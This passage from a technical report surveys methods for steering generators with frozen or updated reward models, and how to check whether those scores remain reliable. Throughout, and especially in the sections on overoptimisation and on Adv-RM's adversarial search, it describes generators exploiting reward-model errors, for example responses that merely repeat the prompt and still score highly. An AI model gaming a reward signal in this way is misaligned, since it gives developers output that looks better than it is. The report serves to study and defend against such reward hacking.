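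They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. A 1.4-billion-parameter generator produced 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n overoptimised, tuning n or μ found the peak gold reward, and tuning the temperature kept soft best-of-n at that peak as n grew. In some runs, the reward model's preferences always conflicted with the gold model's, and the best setting was to ignore the scores and return a random response.

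These methods set one parameter for all prompts, so they can still take too many samples on some prompts and too few on others. Adaptive sample budgets vary the number of samples by prompt, but they are designed to get a correct answer among the samples, not to avoid answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Guiding the generator token by token

Selection can only return a response that the generator wrote unaided, whereas reward-guided decoding changes how each token is chosen. To follow the KL-regularised optimum one token at a time, the system would multiply the generator's probability for each next token by exp(Q/β), where Q measures how good a response the token can lead to. Computing Q exactly would require considering every possible continuation.

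Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested two ways of approximating it. ARGS takes the generator's ten most likely next tokens, adds each to the text so far and has the reward model score the result as if the response ended there. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log(generator's probability) + score/β.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and a score of 1, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 3. At β = 1 the totals are 0.49 and 0.70, so ARGS picks the less likely token. At β = 2 they are −0.01 and −0.80, so it picks the more likely one.

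The reward model was trained on whole responses, but almost every text it scores in ARGS is unfinished, so there is a response shift at nearly every token. A good answer might begin "Many people think that the capital of Australia is Sydney" and then correct the mistake. An accurate reward model should give that opening a low score, because it would be misleading if the text stopped there. ARGS could then avoid a good explanation because of how it starts.

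Controlled Decoding trains a small network to predict the final score from the generator's hidden states partway through a response, so the reward model doesn't have to score unfinished text. For training data, the generator writes several complete responses to each of many prompts, and the frozen reward model scores them. The network's target at the last token is the actual score, and its target at each earlier token is its own average prediction over the tokens that might come next. During decoding, the system uses the network's predictions as Q.

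The predictor can introduce errors of its own. It learns how responses end when the generator continues without guidance, but guidance changes the continuation. It also has to work on prompts outside its training set. Controlled Decoding did not meaningfully improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score with either of two reward models, and doubling the predictor's training data didn't help. ARGS did improve the same generator's score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictor failed to generalise to the test prompts.

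ARGS can also lead to overoptimisation. Strengthening the guidance for Qwen3-8B kept raising the average score, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as unguided ones fell below 40%. Capping the score at each token reduced the problem. With the tightest cap, GPT-4's ratings did not fall even under strong guidance, though the average score was lower.

### Stackelberg reward shaping

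Wang and colleagues argue that developers should not pass a reward model's scores to the generator unchanged, because the KL penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. In their example, a generator gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user scores them 1 and 2. At β = 1, the KL-regularised optimum gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Replacing the scores with 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. But dividing β by three would have the same effect, so the example doesn't show that a new method is needed. Evidence for the method has to come from prompts with many possible answers, where it adjusts the scores for each prompt separately.

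The problem can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader assigns each response a new reward between 0 and B, and the generator, as follower, adopts the KL-regularised optimum for those rewards. The leader aims to maximise the average original score of the generator's responses. Raising a response's new reward increases that average if its original score is above the average, and lowers it if the score is below. The best choice is therefore to assign B to every response whose original score is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it, where the threshold equals the average original score of the resulting policy.

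To find the threshold m, the developer samples about ten responses from the generator, weights those scoring above a trial threshold by exp(B/β), and adjusts the threshold until it equals the weighted average score. In practice, the researchers replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, Bσ(α(r − m)), where r is the response's score and α controls the steepness, so that nearby scores receive similar rewards.

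The threshold can either reduce or increase the harm from overscored responses. In the running example with β = 1/3, the KL-regularised optimum for the raw scores gives a correct answer 45% of the time and an overscored one 46% of the time. With B = 1, the threshold is 0.88, so correct and overscored answers get the same reward, and their shares become 80% and 4%. Raising B to 5/3 moves the threshold to 1.28, above the score for a correct answer, so only overscored answers are rewarded, and the shares become 8% and 60%. Because the method maximises the frozen reward model's score, it cannot detect that the highest scores are wrong, and the developer has to choose a B that avoids this outcome.

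Wang and colleagues tested the method on two preference datasets with 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama generators. It raised the average score in all six comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.32 with ARGS and by 0.14 and 0.27 with Controlled Decoding. They measured these gains with the same reward model that guided the generator, so they also used GPT-4 as a separate judge. On average, GPT-4 rated the shaped response as better than or equal to the unshaped one in 66.8% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of ties, because two equally good methods would each score about 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

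The researchers also trained the Controlled Decoding predictor on questions from Reddit and tested it on dialogue prompts and on HarmfulQA, a collection of malicious requests. Shaping gave the highest average score on both. This shows that the predictor still works when the prompts change, but not that the frozen reward model does, because that same model supplied the scores.

Testing with a second reward model as judge gives better evidence. Shaping raised the second model's average score in all three pairings, from 3.20 to 3.40, from −0.97 to −0.66 and from −4.58 to −4.52. The reward models in the pairing with the smallest gain, 0.06, disagreed on 40% of response pairs and chose the same best response out of ten for only 20% of prompts. Those in the pairing with the largest gain, 0.31, disagreed on 31% of response pairs and chose the same best response for 36% of prompts. Wang and colleagues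 conclude that gains transfer less well between reward models with different preferences. This is plausible, but the reward models use different scales, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared directly.

### Choosing the noise for a fixed image generator

Some image generators turn random noise into a picture in one to four steps, and the same noise always gives the same picture. A developer can therefore change the mix of pictures by changing the mix of noise. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) keep the generator frozen and train a separate network to supply better noise.

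The method relies on an exact correspondence between distributions over noise and distributions over pictures. Let g(z) be the picture that the generator makes from noise z. If we multiply the usual probability of each z by exp(r(g(z))/β) and rescale, the resulting pictures follow the KL-regularised optimum. This works because all noise inputs that lead to the same picture receive the same factor, so the picture's probability changes by that factor too. For example, if 10% of noise inputs lead to one picture and the rest to another, a factor nine times as large for the first picture makes the two equally common.

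The new network, called a noise policy, learns to turn ordinary noise into noise from this distribution. In each round, it produces a batch of noise inputs, the frozen generator turns them into pictures, and the reward model scores the pictures. Training makes inputs with above-average scores more likely, while a penalty keeps the noise close to its original distribution. The method needs only scores, not gradients through the reward model or the generator.

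Shin and colleagues compared the noise policy with searching for good noise separately for each picture. They used the one-step generator SD-Turbo and a frozen model that predicts aesthetic ratings.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Generator runs per picture | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 s |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 s |
| Search without gradients | 6.50 | 482 | 30.78 s |
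| Noise policy | 6.46 | 1 | 0.15 s |

The noise policy achieved about three quarters of the gain from best-of-32 in a small fraction of the time. Training a four-step generator directly raised the target reward but substantially lowered both the diversity of the pictures and their score on ImageReward, a reward model not used in training. The noise policy preserved both better.

The method also worked for text and proteins. A four-step text generator with a noise policy scored 0.94 for staying on a chosen topic, up from 0.14 and close to the 0.96 from best-of-64. For protein structures, the noise policy got a higher reward than best-of-256. Designed amino-acid sequences could still reproduce many of the structures generated with the noise policy, but none of those generated after direct training with one method.

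A noise policy can't produce anything that the frozen generator can't make. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it applies to every method that aims for the same optimum. A noise policy also doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If some noise leads to a picture that the reward model overrates, training will make that noise more likely.

### Cost, reversibility and exposure to reward errors

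Methods that leave the generator's weights unchanged differ mainly in when the developer pays for them.

| Approach | Extra work for each output | Preparation | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n − 1 more samples, and n scores | Labels to choose n | Return a single sample |
| Pessimistic sampling | Up to N samples and scores | Labels to choose β | Return a single sample |
| ARGS | About ten scores per token | Labels to choose the guidance strength | Switch off the guidance |
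| Controlled Decoding | A small network at each token | Scored responses to train the predictor | Remove the predictor |
| Noise policy | A small network before generation | A training run for the noise policy | Restore ordinary noise |
| Training the generator | None | A full training run | Restore the saved weights |

Training the generator takes less compute than selecting outputs at generation time if the model will be used heavily. If a training run samples one million responses, best-of-16, at 15 extra samples per answer, reaches the same number after about 67,000 answers. Training takes more answers than that to save compute, because it also has to update the weights. Token guidance can be slow even for a single answer. In one test, ARGS took about 30 seconds per response with ten candidate tokens at each step and 55 seconds with twenty. Stackelberg shaping added only about 0.0003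 seconds per token.

Developers can also target changes more easily at generation time. They can use different values of n for different prompts, or stop using a reward model on one subject as soon as someone finds a flaw in it. Restoring a generator's saved weights is also simple, but it removes the benefits of training along with the flaw.

The further a method can move the output from what the generator would normally produce, the more exposed it is to reward errors. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so if overscored responses make up 1% of the generator's output, they can make up at most 15% of the selected responses. Training under a KL penalty has no such fixed limit, so a kind of response that the original generator almost never wrote can become common. Token guidance is closer to training in this respect, because small changes at each token multiply over a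 long response. A noise policy aims for the same optimum as KL-regularised training, so keeping the generator frozen protects its general abilities more than it protects against images that the reward model scores too highly.

Developers can also combine training with selection, but using the same frozen reward model for both compounds its errors. If training raises the share of overscored responses from 1% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one in a draw of 16 rises from 15% to 56%. The number of draws, n, that was safe for the original generator may therefore be too high for the trained one, so the developer has to choose n again using labels for the trained generator's responses.

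## Deciding whether the reward model can stay frozen

A frozen reward model is useful only while it ranks the current generator's outputs well, and its accuracy on old preference pairs doesn't show whether it still does. A developer has to label some new outputs to find out whether adapting the generator is still enough. This takes far less work than updating the reward model.

### Checking the scores against new labels

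In an on-policy check, the developer samples two responses from the current generator for each prompt in a random set. Annotators choose the better response without seeing the reward model's scores, and the developer counts how often the reward model scored that response higher.

Suppose the reward model agrees with the annotators on 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/200), about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval is about ±6.6 points and true agreement is probably between 58% and 72%. That is clearly better than guessing and clearly worse than, say, 75% on held-out pairs from the training distribution, but the size of the problem is uncertain. At 65% agreement, choosing by score gives 30% of the improvement over random choice that perfect ranking would give, with a range of 17% to 43% across the interval.

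Halving the interval takes 800 pairs. Comparing two checks is less precise because both have sampling error. With 200 pairs in each, the difference between them has an interval of about ±9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, a developer would need about 1,400 pairs in each check. A developer can therefore use a 200-pair check to detect a badly mismatched reward model, but not to track a slow decline.

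Annotators make mistakes, so the reward model's rate of agreement with them can differ from its true accuracy. Suppose the reward model agrees with them on 65% of pairs. If they pick the truly better response 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the reward model's, its true accuracy t satisfies 0.65 = 0.85t + 0.15(1 − t), so t is about 71%. Having the same annotators relabel some of the old pairs gives a fairer baseline than the accuracy reported when the reward model was new.

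Random pairs also reveal little about rare errors. If 1% of responses are badly overscored, 200 pairs contain about four of them, which can change the agreement rate by only about two percentage points. The developer can find such errors more efficiently by drawing 64 responses to each prompt and labelling whether the highest-scoring response is better than a random one. An overscored response would then have the highest score on 47% of prompts.

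The right remedy depends on the pattern of errors. If most errors are in one subject, the developer can leave that subject out of training. If they are mainly among the top-scoring responses, a stronger penalty or a smaller n may be enough. If the ranking is good but the scores are too high, rescaling will help. But if the reward model also misranks the reference model's ordinary responses, keeping the generator close to the reference model can't make the scores reliable.

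During a training run, the developer can label outputs from several saved copies of the generator and compare them with the reference model's outputs. Adapting the generator to the frozen reward model is no longer enough if the reward model's scores are reliable only for copies that are no better than the reference model, because any constraint tight enough to keep the scores usable would also prevent useful improvement.

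### How reliable the warning signs are

The most direct warning sign is that the reward rises but labelled quality does not improve. A rising reward alone means little, since successful training raises it too. A real improvement also may not show up in the labels. If the generator wins 55% of 200 comparisons with the reference model, the 95% confidence interval is ±6.9 points, which includes the 50% win rate expected with no improvement.

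Average scores can hide differences between a reward model and a gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the whole distribution of scores from each. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, which the averages alone did not show.

Longer responses don't necessarily mean that a generator is exploiting its reward. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a generator on the answer key itself, its average response to MATH-500 problems grew from 837 to 1,049 tokens.

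A developer can measure disagreement between reward models without labels, but it is informative only when it is unusually large. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled data with different random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on the initial generator's responses and −0.70 on responses from a generator trained to provoke disagreement.

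### Collecting new preferences in rounds

The standard way to update a reward model is to collect preferences on the latest generator's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the generator again. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter generator and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model took the place of annotators. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions.

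With the first reward model, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL however the preference data was combined, as long as each round restarted from the original fine-tuned generator. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked best, partly because this used four times as much data. But training on only the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first round. The first round used the same number of pairs, so this gain must come from labelling more relevant outputs, which supports the argument from coverage.

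Gains flattened after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The estimate by Gao and colleagues also implies diminishing returns, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of retrainings. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the generator could move very far from its starting point. A stronger KL penalty would probably reduce both the damage from freezing the reward model and the benefit of updating it.

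The most reliable starting point for each round was the original fine-tuned generator. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest generator instead, it overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily undo the damage from an earlier one. Interpolating between the weights of earlier generators gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

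### Searching for overscored responses

Preferences on a generator's usual outputs reveal an error only after the generator has started to make it. Adversarial training looks for errors in advance. In the method from Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM, an attacking generator learns to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other, and λ is between 8 and 12. This applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward.

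The researchers attacked three leading reward models, of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges reviewed 50 pairs of responses for each model and confirmed that it had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The models had different weaknesses. The 27-billion-parameter model, for example, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt.

To repair a reward model, they paired about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary responses to the same prompts, marked the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. With real preference data, generators trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. In a test with a gold reward, the peak reward was only slightly higher, so the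 main benefit was protection against later decline.

This method needs no human labels, but it used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. At a 79% success rate, up to a fifth of the new, automatically labeled pairs may have the wrong label or no clear winner. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained generator worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The search also can't find an overscored response if the second reward model overrates it too.

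Ordinary training won't necessarily find a weakness that an attacker finds. In the gold-reward test, the attacker succeeded on 99% of training prompts. Ordinary training for three times the best number of steps produced a misranked pair on only 8%, and its outputs often had at most minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. Developers would have few reward models left if they rejected every one that a determined attacker could fool.

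### Reweighting old labels

A developer can also retrain the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to old examples that resemble current outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this with importance weighting, which multiplies each old example's loss by the probability ratio w. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the new distribution, which is the same identity that the coverage bound uses.

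This can help even when labels are plentiful. If a reward model can't represent the true reward everywhere, it will make errors somewhere, and the weights move those errors away from the responses that now matter. The paper finds that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data. Correcting the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the method makes several policy updates between retrainings.

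Reweighting uses the data less efficiently as the generator moves away. The effective number of examples is commonly estimated as the actual number divided by the average of w², and that average equals the constant C² from the coverage bound. In the earlier example, where overscored responses grew from 1% to 50% of the output, C² was about 25. Ten thousand old labels would then have an effective number of about 400, and 100 of them would carry half the total weight. Reweighting also can't supply information about a kind of response that no annotator judged. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses old preferences in another way, by continually adapting the reward model to the current generator's responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better generalization.

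### Feeding the generator's hidden states to the reward model

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), updates only a small part of the reward model. It keeps the language-model component frozen and adds an attention layer that takes the generator's hidden states as input. The scoring layer combines this information with the reward model's usual summary of the text. Early in training, the score depends almost entirely on that summary, but the hidden states gradually get more weight.

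After each policy update, R2M trains the attention layer and scoring layer on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating the highest as preferred. No person labels these pairs. A second term in the loss widens the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two dialogue generators, and ordinary win rates for a generator that writes summaries.

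| Reward model during training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

When hidden states were added through a new, untrained layer, the frozen reward model did worse than it did without them. The untrained layer passed on little useful information, and replacing the hidden states with random noise had a similar effect on the Llama generator, with a win rate of 25.4%. The result shows only that the reward model has to learn how to use hidden states, so it isn't evidence against freezing.

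It is less clear why the full method works. Its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so an overscored wrong answer can become the preferred example and reinforce the mistake. The summary results suggest this risk is real, since updating only the scoring layer lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, a loss that R2M avoided. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4, not people, R2M's accuracy ended at 77.4% and 78.6% in the two dialogue runs, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to useful information in the hidden states.

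Wider score gaps may also explain part of the gain. When the researchers removed the preference loss and kept only the term that widens the gaps, the Llama generator still reached 31.5%, keeping about half of R2M's improvement over the frozen reward model. This fits the earlier finding that low reward variance slows training. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit by rescaling the frozen scores, but the experiment didn't test this.

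### Updating after every batch of labels

With new labels arriving continuously, a developer can update the reward model and generator together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four approaches using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma generator:

- Offline training collects all the labels on the starting generator's responses, fits the reward model once and freezes it.
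- Periodic training collects labels on the latest generator's responses and retrains both models from their starting weights after every 25,600 labels.
- Online training makes small updates to both models after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration does the same but chooses which responses to label.

To make that choice, the last approach samples 16 responses to a prompt. A hundred small scoring networks, which all take the same language model's output as input, each predict the winner of every possible pair. The system requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it chose the pair "positive" and "neutral" over a pair of differently worded "positive" responses.

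With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training with 200,000. This is strong evidence that labels on current outputs can be much more useful than labels on old ones, especially since the researchers used early stopping for offline training, choosing its best saved generator. But updating the reward model accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, because the method also chose informative pairs to label.

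The same simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the labels and scored the results. Training on its preferences could therefore raise the measured win rate even where people would disagree with them. The claimed thousandfold reduction in labels at one million labels is an extrapolation, because it requires extending the offline curve to one billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

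Online updating can also be unstable. In the researchers' tests, earlier online methods improved at first and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and restoring an earlier generator avoided it, but both gave worse results than the new method. The researchers instead added a small positive constant to the training signal, which is normally the predicted chance that a response beats the other response in its pair, minus one half. The constant makes both responses slightly more likely than they would otherwise become, and this prevented the collapse.

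### A target that moves with the generator

Updating can change what the reward model measures. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, study this in a setting where a student model learns from a stronger model's text. The reward model learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and both it and the student keep training. For a given prompt, its ideal score for a response is

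log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + a constant.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then about 2.8 higher than for B. If the student matches the teacher, the difference is zero. If it overshoots and gives A 90% of the time, B scores higher by about 0.8, even though the teacher hasn't changed. A reward model trained on human preferences has a more stable target, because a person's choice between two given responses doesn't depend on how often the generator writes them.

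The researchers made the target steadier by replacing half of each reward-model batch with comparisons saved from recent steps, while still training the student only on its new responses. Across two student models and three judges, this raised average quality scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over using only the latest responses. In one run, the reward model's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times. These gains are modest, but like the results on iterated preference training, they support keeping old comparisons when adding new ones.

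Some developers now use a judge that changes along with the generator. In an early example, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judges its own answers to open-ended questions and votes over several judgements. With six votes, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 87.0% to 89.6%. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with a generative one that follows written criteria, and that the policy itself serves as this reward model. They describe Kimi K3's judge as an agent that writes its own criteria and ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They note that neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

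A judge of this kind can improve as the generator does, so it need not fall behind on difficult material. But the two may make the same mistakes, and Lu and colleagues found that models gained little from checking their own finished solutions. Progress is also harder to measure, because the average score can rise when responses improve or when the judge becomes more lenient. A developer can tell these apart by having every version of the judge score the same set of human-labelled pairs. If agreement with the human labels falls on this set, the judge has become worse, but if it falls only on new outputs, those outputs have become harder to judge.

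### Deciding how to spend new labels

The large saving reported by Asghari and colleagues applies most directly to a developer who has not yet bought any labels. A developer with a finished reward model has already paid for its labels and only needs to know what more would achieve. If the reward model was trained on 80,000 pairs, another 1,000 would make up just over 1% of the combined data, so they may have little effect unless they target the model's errors or are given extra weight in training. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, each round's new pairs made up at least a quarter of all pairs collected so far.

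It therefore makes sense to check about 200 pairs first and update the reward model only if the errors affect outputs that the developer wants to keep. The developer can add the labels from the check to the training data, but then has to set aside new ones to test the updated model independently. The developer also has to refit any settings based on the old scores, including stored percentiles, calibration parameters and the best value of n, before using the new scores.
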